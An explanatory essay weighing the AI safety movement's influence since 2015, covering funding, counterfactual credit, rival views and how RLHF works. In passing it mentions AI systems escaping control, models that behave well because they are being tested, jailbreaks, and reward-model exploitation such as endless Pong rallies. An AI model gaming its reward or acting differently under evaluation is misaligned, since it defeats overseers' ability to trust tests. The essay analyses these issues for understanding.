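# What the AI safety movement has changed since 2015, and what that shows about its influence

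## The movement and how its influence can be judged

The AI safety movement is a loose network of researchers, funders, campaigners and company employees who try to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They worry about dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure and AI systems that escape human control, and many think the worst of these could cause human extinction. The movement's ideas go back to about 2000, but its present form dates from around 2015, when large donors and new AI companies entered a field that had consisted almost entirely of two small institutes.

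Since 2015, people have both credited and blamed the movement for a method of training chatbots on human preferences, the founding of leading AI companies, those companies' written safety policies, government institutes that test AI models, laws in Europe and the United States, and the calls in 2026 to slow AI development. How much of this did the movement cause, and did any of it make a catastrophe less likely? Both answers depend on who counts as part of the movement and what counts as influence.

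### Who belongs to the movement

The AI safety movement has no formal membership. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, likened belonging to it to being a progressive or a conservative, because members are people who share certain concerns and the boundaries are fluid. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, used funding to define the group they studied, which was the people and organisations that work on extreme AI risks through private philanthropy. That definition suits a study of donors, but it does not easily cover an engineer who does safety research on a company salary. A broader definition includes everyone who has worked since about 2015 to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI, inside or outside the AI companies.

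On the broader definition, the movement includes research groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. It also includes funders, above all Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Campaign groups such as the Future of Life Institute are part of it too, as are the safety staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The neighbouring field of AI ethics concentrates on harms from systems already in use, such as bias and loss of privacy. It shares some of the movement's aims but has mostly stayed separate from it.

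Company staff are the difficult case because the movement's ties to the industry are old and personal. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became their first investor. Dario Amodei led the safety team at OpenAI before leaving to start Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, later moved that stake into a nonprofit so they would not profit from it personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

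An assessment of the movement's influence depends on whether the movement includes staff at AI companies. If it does, the movement can claim the safety research and safety policies that those staff produced, but it must also answer for whatever their companies did to speed up the race to build more powerful AI. Campos and Schiff describe a community split on this point: one part sees OpenAI and Anthropic as far more careful than a competitor such as Meta, while another sees them as the main culprits in the acceleration. If company staff are excluded, the movement has fewer achievements and fewer harms to its name. It would be a mistake to count Anthropic's researchers as insiders when listing achievements and as outsiders when listing harms.

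A middle position counts safety staff as members of the movement, but not the firm as a whole. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and many of them do ordinary commercial work. On this view, a company's decision counts toward the movement's record only to the extent that people acting on safety grounds influenced it. That is reasonable for a research team inside Google, but much harder to apply to a company whose founders said they started it for the sake of safety.

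### Growth since 2015

In 2014 almost all work on AI safety took place at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which together spent $1.75 million on it. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put the field's spending at $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes. Elon Musk's gift of $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 paid for some of these programmes. At the end of 2016 MIRI was still the largest technical group, with only seven research fellows, and Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers.

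By 2023 Open Philanthropy alone had granted a total of $330 million. Its successor, Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 (*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). One recent grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, is more than twenty times the whole field's estimated spending in 2016. Staff numbers have grown more slowly. By a rough count, AI safety organisations had about 400 people working on the subject in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, not counting many academics who do similar work under another name.

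Funding for AI safety has clearly grown, but the exact rate is uncertain. AI Impacts estimated money spent, including a guess of $300,000 a year for each company researcher, so a researcher who moved from a charity to DeepMind raised the total a great deal while perhaps adding little research. Coefficient Giving counts money committed, some of which grantees will spend over several years. Estimates conflict even for a single recent year. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that all funders gave $111.2 million in 2024, well below what Coefficient Giving reports for itself.

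Government funding also makes the movement's influence harder to judge. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 events since 2005, shows public funds overtaking philanthropy around 2023, largely through new national institutes and research programmes. But people also credit the movement with these institutes, so including their budgets in its size counts them twice, as part of its resources and as evidence of its influence.

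The movement was only partly responsible for the growth. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) attributes the influx of talent and money after 2014 to the attention drawn by Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and by rapid progress in deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. The book came from within the movement, but the progress in deep learning would have alarmed some people even if the movement had not existed.

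### Four levels of change

"Influence" can mean several things. Kolb, in *Protest and Opportunities*, a study of what social movements achieve, points out that the word "outcomes" covers events as unlike one another as a shift in the federal budget, a change in public opinion and the hiring of officials. For AI safety it helps to separate four levels:

- Ideas discussed: politicians, journalists or engineers take up the movement's concerns.
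- Documents adopted: a company publishes a policy, governments sign a declaration, a legislature passes a law.
- Conduct altered: a company or government does something that it would otherwise not have done, such as delaying a release or giving outside testers access to a model.
- Risk reduced: the probability or the scale of a catastrophe falls.

Evidence that a movement has influence at one level is easy to mistake for evidence that it has influence at the next. Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2006) found strong signs that the American environmental movement had put issues on the agenda of Congress, but no evidence that its activities directly affected the passage of environmental laws, even when political conditions were favourable. Similarly, Frazier judged that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development had won headlines but done nothing to slow the technology.

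Organizations also don't always do what their documents say. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records that the company disbanded the team in May 2024. A count of successes based on documents would have included the announcement in 2023 and might never have been corrected. Laws can also be undone after they pass. In a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Teles and Schmitt contrasted American airline deregulation, which survived strong early opposition, with the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which looked momentous at the time but was then undone piece by piece. They advised funders to judge a reform over the longest period they can manage.

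Companies do many safe-looking things that are good for business anyway, such as making chatbots that refuse to insult users. A change in conduct is stronger evidence of the movement's influence when it makes a company or government give up speed, money or competitive position.

The last step, from conduct to risk, is the hardest to document. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) calls safety an evidence-of-absence problem because researchers have to justify the belief that an unacceptable failure will not happen. Passing tests is not enough to justify that belief, particularly if a model can behave well because it is being tested. In a pilot review of ten papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external adversarial test of its central claim. Only one person read the papers, and with a sample of ten the true rate could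 be up to about 28%, but independent checking would still be uncommon at that rate.

More safety work may also fail to reduce the danger, even if the work is good. A cautious company that holds back a model may let a careless one take the lead. Research meant to make AI safer may also make it more useful, and so speed up the development of stronger systems. Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation central to the movement, closed one of its core programmes because of serious doubts about whether the programme had done more good than harm.

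Influence need not pass through the levels in order. A safety team can persuade its managers to delay a release without any published policy, and a law that changes nothing at first may give a regulator powers to use later. A claim of influence at one level therefore needs evidence from that level.

### What would have happened otherwise

At every level, a change that followed the movement's efforts may have had other causes. This problem is usually described in terms of counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the movement. Campos and Schiff give the example of a researcher who wins a grant. If ten other teams are pursuing the same result, the grant's counterfactual effect is much smaller than the result itself, because another team would probably have found it.

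Counterfactual reasoning has failed to settle a dispute over Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI succeed and therefore sped up AI. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere or a little earlier, so the grant hardly affected the pace of progress and may have bought some say over the company's approach to safety. Both sides accept the same facts but disagree about what would have happened without the grant, which nobody can observe.

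A hypothetical example shows how much an estimate of the movement's influence depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a government opens an institute to test AI models at the start of 2024, after a campaign by safety advocates, and the institute tests ten models a year. Suppose also that without the campaign, the same government would have opened the same institute at the start of 2026, because its officials were already worried. By the end of 2033, the institute has tested 100 models; without the campaign, it would have tested 80. The advocates can take credit for the two extra years of testing, or 20 models, but not for the institute's existence. If they claim credit for all 100, they overstate their effect fivefold.

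The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If, without the advocates, there was a one-in-four chance that the government would never have opened an institute, the expected number of tests without them falls to 60, which doubles their effect to 40. If the campaign also secured early access to unreleased models, which a later institute would have lacked, the advocates can claim credit for that improvement in every year it lasts. The two years may also matter more if the most dangerous models arrive in them. These estimates cover only changes in conduct, since the number of tests does not measure how many disasters they prevented.

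Some outcomes are overdetermined, meaning that they have several causes, each sufficient alone. Suppose that in the invented country a serious AI accident would have pushed the government into opening its institute in the same month even without the campaign. The advocates' counterfactual effect on the opening is then zero, even if the minister acted on their memorandum. Now suppose there are two advocacy groups, each able to win the institute alone. If only one group is removed, the institute still opens, so neither made a difference individually, although the two together may have been entirely responsible. If the institute needed both groups, each can truthfully say that the institute would not exist without it, and the credit adds up to 200%. The effect of the whole movement is therefore a separate question from the effect of any one organisation, and it cannot be measured by adding up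 the organisations' claims.

### Tracing the steps

Researchers who study lobbying face the same difficulty. Their most common method is process tracing, which tests a causal claim against the step-by-step record of who proposed, opposed and changed what. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) lists what to look for: what the group wanted, whom it could reach, how the decision-makers responded, how closely the outcome matched the group's wishes, and whether the group was satisfied. One well-known study used such evidence to argue that an association of industrialists helped bring about the Single European Act of the 1980s. The association had access to the key politicians, its ideas reappeared in their decisions, and the timing fitted.

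Process tracing is good at exposing false claims of influence. For example, it can show that a clause was in the official draft before an advocacy group proposed it, so the group did not originate it. The method is weaker when an outcome had more than one sufficient cause, because it follows the cause that operated and can miss another that would have produced the same result. A memorandum on the minister's desk is evidence of a path to the decision, but it does not show what the minister would have done without it. A researcher needs comparisons to judge that, for example with a similar country where the movement was weak.

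Dür adds that process tracing tends to underestimate influence, since private meetings leave gaps in the evidence and a strict researcher treats a gap as a sign that nothing happened. It can also miss cases in which officials give a powerful group what it wants before the group asks. The main alternative, comparing outcomes with what each group wanted, tends to overestimate influence because it counts results that a group merely liked as results it caused. For example, a safety group may want a company to publish a testing policy, and the company may do so because its customers want one too. Combining the methods can correct some of the bias, but the researcher still has to decide what to do when the methods give different results.

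Even with a complete record, people can disagree about what counts as success. Dür cites a study of oil companies that succeeded in blocking a European compensation fund for oil spills. Its author still rated their influence as modest because it was limited to technical questions. Conversely, a group that loses may have prevented something worse. An AI bill that passes in a weakened form could be a defeat for its sponsors, or a considerable achievement if the industry was about to kill it.

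### Biases in the record

Most of the people who know what happened have an interest in how the story is told. Advocates need donors, and the Stanford Social Innovation Review article observes that when a law passes, many groups will claim to have been the decisive force behind it, although no successful campaign is the work of one organisation. Politicians have the opposite incentive and like to say that nobody swayed them. Opponents may exaggerate a group's power to provoke a public backlash, while the group itself may play down its power to avoid provoking a counter-lobby. Dür notes that in European trade policy, campaigners complain that business has all the influence, and business complains about the campaigners. Claims of influence in an advocacy group's annual report, or from an AI investor who says safety advocates are secretly behind regulation, are therefore poor evidence of the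 advocates' strength.

Much of the documentation also comes from inside the movement or from people it pays. Transformer, for example, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. This is a reason to prefer drafts, votes, budgets and dated company decisions to anyone's recollection, though it does not make Transformer's reporting wrong. Public fights attract more study than quiet technical choices, and recent years are better documented than early ones. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* acknowledges that part of the surge it shows in 2024 and 2025 comes from more thorough collection.

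If a safety measure prevents a catastrophe, no archive can show that it did, because the years that follow look just like years in which there was never any danger. Campos and Schiff note that funders therefore rely on indirect signs of progress, and that each funder chooses those signs based on what it already believes about where the danger lies. Someone who thinks advanced AI is easy to control will see a decade without disaster as proof that the movement was unnecessary, while someone who thinks it is hard to control can see the same decade as the movement's greatest success.

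## Four views of the movement's record

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same events since 2015. Defenders of the AI safety movement say it changed how companies build AI and what governments require of them. Sceptics answer that commerce, accidents and ordinary politics would have brought about most of those changes anyway. Harsher critics, including some people inside the movement, say its main effect was to speed up the technology it feared. Other critics say that talk of human extinction has strengthened the leading AI companies and drawn attention away from harms already happening.

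Much of this argument takes place within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many of AI safety's early donors and researchers came from effective altruism. Some effective altruists defend the record and others criticize it, and some critics hold two of these views.

### The movement changed practice and law

The blogger Scott Alexander published a widely shared list of effective altruists' achievements in *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023). At the time, effective altruism was in the news for its ties to the crypto fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried and its role in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Eleven of the entries concern AI. They include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer, and early work on interpretability,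 the study of what goes on inside a model. Alexander also credits effective altruists with helping to found Anthropic, helping the British government create its Frontier AI Taskforce, and persuading AI companies to test their models for dangerous behaviour before release. Above all, he credits them with building a field from nothing to the point where scientists as eminent as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it.

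Alexander counted something as an achievement if effective altruists had paid for it or done the work. He included RLHF because at least two of the original paper's six authors, including the lead author Paul Christiano, called themselves effective altruists. This is good evidence of who did the work, but not of whether someone else would have done it a year later. Most of the eleven entries also record influence, such as board seats, allies in government and a favourable opinion poll, which is little evidence that the danger fell. One entry was OpenAI's promise of computing power to its safety team, which it disbanded six months after he published the list.

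Holden Karnofsky makes a narrower claim with a clearer mechanism in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky believes Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP) made its models much harder to "jailbreak", or trick into breaking their rules, when a user wants help with chemical or biological weapons, and that the company would not have done this without something very like the policy. A company with an RSP states in advance which safeguards it needs before it can safely build or release a model with particular dangerous abilities. Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to develop the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first RSP that September.

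The explanation is mostly about coordination within the company. Strong protection against jailbreaks needs researchers to build filters, engineers to run them cheaply on every conversation, and sales staff to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters block. Partners that sell the model on other platforms have to run the same filters. Each group has its own managers and priorities, and without a shared goal some would do the work and others would not. A published policy gave everyone the same target, and an official could press those who fell behind. Karnofsky adds that the threat of embarrassment was enough to make the policy work, even if nobody thought the company would stop training models.

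The case for wider influence rests on imitation. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and regulators in several places have built on them. Karnofsky suggests that company practice might turn into law because officials worry about slowing the industry down and so find it much easier to require what companies already do. Officials' caution also limits what this method can achieve. Karnofsky concedes that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under set conditions. Anthropic (2026) itself judged that its policy had produced stronger safeguards but little of the hoped-for agreement about the risks.

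Karnofsky has a stake in the matter, having joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewriting of the policy, but his account is not entirely favourable. He is unsure whether the work on jailbreaks deserved all the effort it received, and he thinks the old policy was starting to distort the company's judgement of its own models.

### Most of it would have happened anyway

In a Bloomberg column that Financial Advisor (2024) republished, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that the AI safety movement had died in May 2024. He thought it had peaked with the pause letter in March 2023. Since then, a Senate working group under Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, had published plans that centred on funding AI research and keeping the United States ahead of China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all released better products that spring. Stock markets were at record highs, which Cowen thought unlikely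 if the end of the world were near, and leading scientific journals were not publishing models of AI-caused extinction. Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, had also written a more optimistic book.

Cowen cared about safety, but he expected AI to become safe in the same way as the printing press and the computer. People worked out few of the dangers of those inventions in advance and dealt with problems as they arose. Cowen expected AI companies to release systems, watch what went wrong and improve them. On this view a safety movement is largely unnecessary, because companies will make AI safe in the ordinary course of fixing their products. The argument depends on early mistakes being small enough to learn from. Many in the movement believe that the first serious failure of a very powerful system could be the last, in which case the printing press is a poor guide.

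Parts of the column have not held up well. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slower pace, and Cowen had already described hundreds of state bills as the biggest obstacle to AI development. Both facts are hard to reconcile with his claim that the movement was dead. The stock market argument was weak from the start, because an investor who expected human extinction would gain little by selling shares beforehand. Cowen was more accurate about federal politics. Nearly two years after the column, Anthropic wrote that discussions of safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level.

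Sceptics within effective altruism question whether the movement caused the changes credited to it. Films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had made dangerous thinking machines familiar decades before any charity funded work on the risk, so capable chatbots might have alarmed politicians and the public without the movement. Interpretability research has an obvious commercial use, since customers dislike depending on a product nobody understands, and any company selling AI agents has to stop them misbehaving. These sceptics add that when governments do act, they often talk about fake pornography and lost jobs, which were never the movement's main concerns.

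David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, has made the commercial argument most bluntly. In a September 2026 post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes at length, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they faced huge legal liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that unpredictable models already did worse in the market. Trading some raw power for reliability was therefore "simply good business". On this account, what researchers call alignment was another name for giving customers what they want.

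This explanation works well for polite and reliable chatbots, but less well for safeguards that customers dislike. Anthropic's weapons filters sometimes blocked harmless work by paying users, and the company had to handle their complaints and requests for exemptions. Fear of lawsuits might still account for the filters, but that would leave open why the company built them when it did and to that standard. Even if the company would have built the filters anyway, the movement could still take credit if it got them built sooner.

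### The movement sped up the race

The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, accepts that the movement had a large effect and regrets it. Henryaj came to effective altruism in about 2013 and credits its members with seeing early how important AI would become, but objects to what they did with that insight. RLHF, whose value for safety people still dispute, turned programs that continued text into assistants that companies could sell. Effective altruists also helped discover scaling laws, which predict how much a language model will improve as it gets larger. Without those predictions, henryaj argues, nobody would have risked hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run.

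Henryaj uses Dario Amodei's career as the main example, relying on the journalist Karen Hao's account of OpenAI. In that account, Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand specialised chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them to train one new language model. Many colleagues doubted that it would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually. Other leaders backed Amodei. He later left to found Anthropic, which built models to compete with OpenAI's.

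Henryaj compares this with the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb. Szilard at first kept the findings quiet and urged colleagues to do the same. He pressed the American government to build a bomb only once the Germans seemed to be working on one. Henryaj suspects that AI had no equivalent of the German programme, since it is not obvious that anyone else was spending millions on training language models, or wanted to. American companies later justified their speed by the need to stay ahead of China, but their success may have drawn Chinese companies into the race. Henryaj admits that all of this might have happened anyway.

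The other part of the charge concerns money. Salon (2024) accused the investor Jaan Tallinn of helping to start the race to build human-level AI, which he fears could end in extinction, by investing early in DeepMind. Defenders reply, as they do about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, that the money would have come from elsewhere, and add that an ordinary venture capitalist would not have spent the profits on safety research. That defence is plausible for Anthropic in 2021 but harder to assess for DeepMind in 2010, when it was a small company and far fewer people took general AI seriously.

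These critics care so much about acceleration because they think the stakes are so large. When Pablo (2023) shared Alexander's list on a forum for effective altruists, Eli Lifland replied that several of the AI achievements, including RLHF and the founding of Anthropic, might have done more harm than good. Alexander had set effective altruism's mistakes against the 200,000 lives its charities had saved. Lifland pointed out that 200,000 people are about 0.0025% of everyone alive, so a change of 0.0025 percentage points in the risk of human extinction would kill or save as many people on average, even ignoring future generations. By that arithmetic, a single good or bad decision about AI could outweigh all the lives those charities had saved. Lifland still thought the movement had probably been positive overall.

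Defenders reply to the charge of acceleration that if the movement is to blame for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, it should also get credit for the field of AI safety research and for the institutions that listen to it. They argue that without the movement, the world might have reached today's systems a few years later, with hardly anyone prepared for them. This reply has force, but it depends on the movement having sped up AI by only a short time, and on the preparation being worth more than the time lost.

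### Fear of extinction serves the leading companies

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks the debate about AI has once again turned to existential risk at the expense of dangers that exist today. Shoker made this criticism to the Associated Press in September 2026, after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned about the dangers of their own systems, and said that armed forces already use AI to kill people (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). On this view, a company would rather discuss a hypothetical superintelligence than its part in warfare and surveillance, because the superintelligence makes its product sound powerful and has not yet harmed anyone.

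Sacks also distrusts the warnings, but whereas Shoker thinks the companies are escaping scrutiny, he thinks they are about to win protection from competition. In the September post he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were a duopoly at the leading edge of AI and could slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frightened them. To him, asking for a new system of approvals and relief from competition law looked like "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. He also argued that METR, the outside evaluator Amodei had suggested, was not independent because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

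Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that audits burden small companies more than large ones, because an audit costs roughly the same for both. If an audit cost $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of its revenue on it, and a start-up with $10 million would spend half of its revenue. Legal liability, by contrast, grows with the harm a product can do, so it weighs most on the companies with the most powerful and widely used models. On this argument, a leading company that asks for audits and keeps quiet about liability is choosing the rule that hurts its rivals more. The conclusion depends on how the law is drafted, however, because a law that applied only to the largest developers would spare the start-up.

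Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the big AI companies were using safety to protect themselves from competitors shortly before selling shares to the public. Conrad Stosz, who once led the US government's AI testing centre, pointed out that the companies had not asked for more oversight from that centre. They preferred to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors.

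A person can make this charge and still take the risk of extinction seriously. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now runs an advocacy group, fears the same catastrophes that the companies describe, but he thinks the companies' talk serves to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to do something about them. Sacks, by contrast, told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that the fear was "becoming a panic" and that a general pause would let China race ahead.

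The companies reject the accusation. An Anthropic spokesperson said it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models. In August, Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Sacks has interests of his own. His past investments include Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, competes with Anthropic.

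The companies' lobbying counts against the movement if their chief executives are members of it. If only researchers and campaigners are members, a critic has to show that the movement's arguments helped the companies justify their lobbying, which is a weaker claim but not an absurd one.

### What 17 insiders called mistakes

Some people inside the movement share outsiders' views of it. Euan McLean of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, interviewed 17 experts in the field between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). McLean asked them all roughly the same questions, ending with whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes.

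Nine of them thought the movement had relied too much on long theoretical arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and too little on experiments. Eight called it too insular. Some of the eight regretted its quarrels with AI ethics researchers, who often want the same tests and audits, and others wanted closer ties with universities or the social sciences. Six criticised its public messaging. Four of the six thought some voices were too extreme, while David Krueger, an AI researcher, thought people were too timid about saying that AI might take over. Four complained that members deferred too readily to a few leading thinkers. Three said the movement had neglected public opinion and government policy for too long, and three thought that campaigning for a pause was a mistake.

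The answers about companies are the most relevant to the charge that the movement accelerated AI development. Five of the 17 said the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. Daniel Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong. Adam Gleave, of FAR.AI, said the community's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world". Jamie Bernardi was more positive about OpenAI because the release of ChatGPT had got politicians' attention. Richard Ngo, who shares the movement's concerns, made a complaint similar to Sacks's. Ngo said the community had tried so hard to gain money, jobs and influence that outsiders could not easily tell its good intentions from a mere pursuit of power.

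Evan Hubinger defended the early theorists on the grounds that they had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. Their focus on theory could therefore have been reasonable in 2014 even if it looked like a mistake in 2024.

These interviews cannot settle how good or bad the movement's record is. McLean chose people for their seniority and for a spread of opinions and backgrounds, but also because they were easy to reach. Everyone in the sample took AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously, which left out anyone who thinks, as Cowen does, that the whole approach was unnecessary. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, although many of those interviewed criticised it. McLean changed the questions over time and did not raise every topic with everyone, so a count such as "five of 17" means that at least five people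 held a view and thought it worth mentioning, not that the other twelve disagreed. Because people who are asked about mistakes will name some, the interviews are also a poor way to weigh the movement's successes against its failures.

### Where the views part

The four views disagree about whether the changes would have happened without the movement, and the answer affects both how much credit and how much blame it deserves. Anyone who thinks another team would soon have invented RLHF can give the movement little credit or blame for it. Critics who hold the movement responsible for the race must believe, as Alexander does, that its members made a large difference. Cowen and the sceptics within effective altruism can consistently discount both the achievements and the damage. It is less consistent to treat Anthropic's safeguards as inevitable but its founding as a disaster that only effective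 altruists could have caused.

The views also differ on whether the changes held once keeping them required sacrifices. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts by a contributor to the original proposal for responsible scaling policies, is pessimistic. The hope in 2024 was that companies would halt development if tests found dangerous abilities. By 2026, most company policies were looser than Anthropic's first one, Anthropic had loosened its own, and so much of the movement's talent had gone to Anthropic that the movement barely existed apart from it. *Have we already lost?* also notes that most government institutes and company safety teams had survived, and some had grown. Karnofsky would say that whether companies halt is the wrong test, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. That is also a reply to Sacks's advice to go ahead and slow down.

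People who agree about what the movement changed could still disagree about whether it lowered or raised the risk of catastrophe. Two people could agree that it brought powerful AI forward by two years and doubled the number of people able to make it safe. One might think the lost time was decisive, and the other that extra years are of little use when nobody has models to study. Cowen's admirers would say the danger was never large enough for either effect to matter much.

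Shoker, Sacks and Rolfes all think the leading companies gained, whether in reputation, protection from rivals or share price. Even if they are right, the safety measures may still be useful, since a rule that suits Anthropic can also prevent an accident. And people who acted from real fear may have enriched a few companies without making anyone safer. The motives of the people who asked for a rule, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about its effects.

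## Training AI from human feedback: safety research that became standard practice

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017, partly because they worried about AI systems whose goals differ from ours. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT in 2022. By 2023 it had become the central method for fine-tuning the best language models, according to the survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*. Both defenders and critics of the movement cite RLHF because of its commercial success.

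### How the method works

Companies first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably do what a user asks. When researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced a list of other story requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described a three-step remedy that produced an improved model, InstructGPT.

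People begin by writing good answers to a range of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning. Next, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them. Engineers use the rankings to fit a separate "reward model", which gives each answer a score, r. The scores should predict which of two answers a person would prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

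Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred (7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72)). If the person did prefer A, training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the person preferred B, training pushes them the other way, almost three times as hard, because the prediction was further from the truth. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) took the formula from a 1952 statistical model and compared it to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

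In the last step the language model learns by trial and error. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. But the reward model is only a rough copy of human judgement, and if training pushes too hard it will find answers that score well and read badly. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty when the model drifts too far from the version that learned by imitation:

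net reward = r(answer) − β × ln(new probability of the answer / old probability)

The number β sets how strict the penalty is. If β is 0.1, a good answer that scores 2 and has become ten times more likely loses 0.23, which leaves 1.77. A bizarre answer might score 3 because of a flaw in the reward model, but if it has become ten billion times more likely, it loses 2.30 and keeps only 0.70. The good answer now scores higher, so the penalty stops the model from exploiting the flaw. It would not do so if the bizarre answer needed only a small increase in likelihood.

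### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Christiano and colleagues tested the idea on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The learning system was never given the true score. Instead, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. With 700 choices, the system did nearly as well on the robotics tasks as one trained on the true score. The Atari results, with 5,500 choices per game, were more mixed. The system beat ordinary training at a driving game but never got past the first level of Q*bert. The researchers also used 900 choices, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a scoring rule.

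One of their failures was an early example of a problem later seen in chatbots. When the researchers collected all the human judgements at the start of training, the system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. It had learned only the part of the goal that the reward model captured.

Christiano and colleagues cited earlier work on learning from human ratings and rankings, and wrote that their algorithm followed the same approach as papers from 2012 and 2014. Their advance was to make this approach work cheaply with modern neural networks. They put the cost of an Atari run at about $36 of human labour and $25 of computing.

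In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano recounts how the method reached commercial products. He first wrote about the topic in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, where his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use feedback from real people instead of simulated feedback. A prototype with language models that year did not look promising. Geoffrey Irving, who joined in mid-2017, built a larger team that finished its first language-model project in 2019. Irving then left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over and refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe led the work to include it in them. The same few people, several of them motivated by safety, developed the idea most of the way from theory to product, which is strong evidence that the movement caused this to happen when and where it did.

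For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. The contractors wrote example answers to some of the prompts in a set of about 13,000, and ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few worked examples to follow. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

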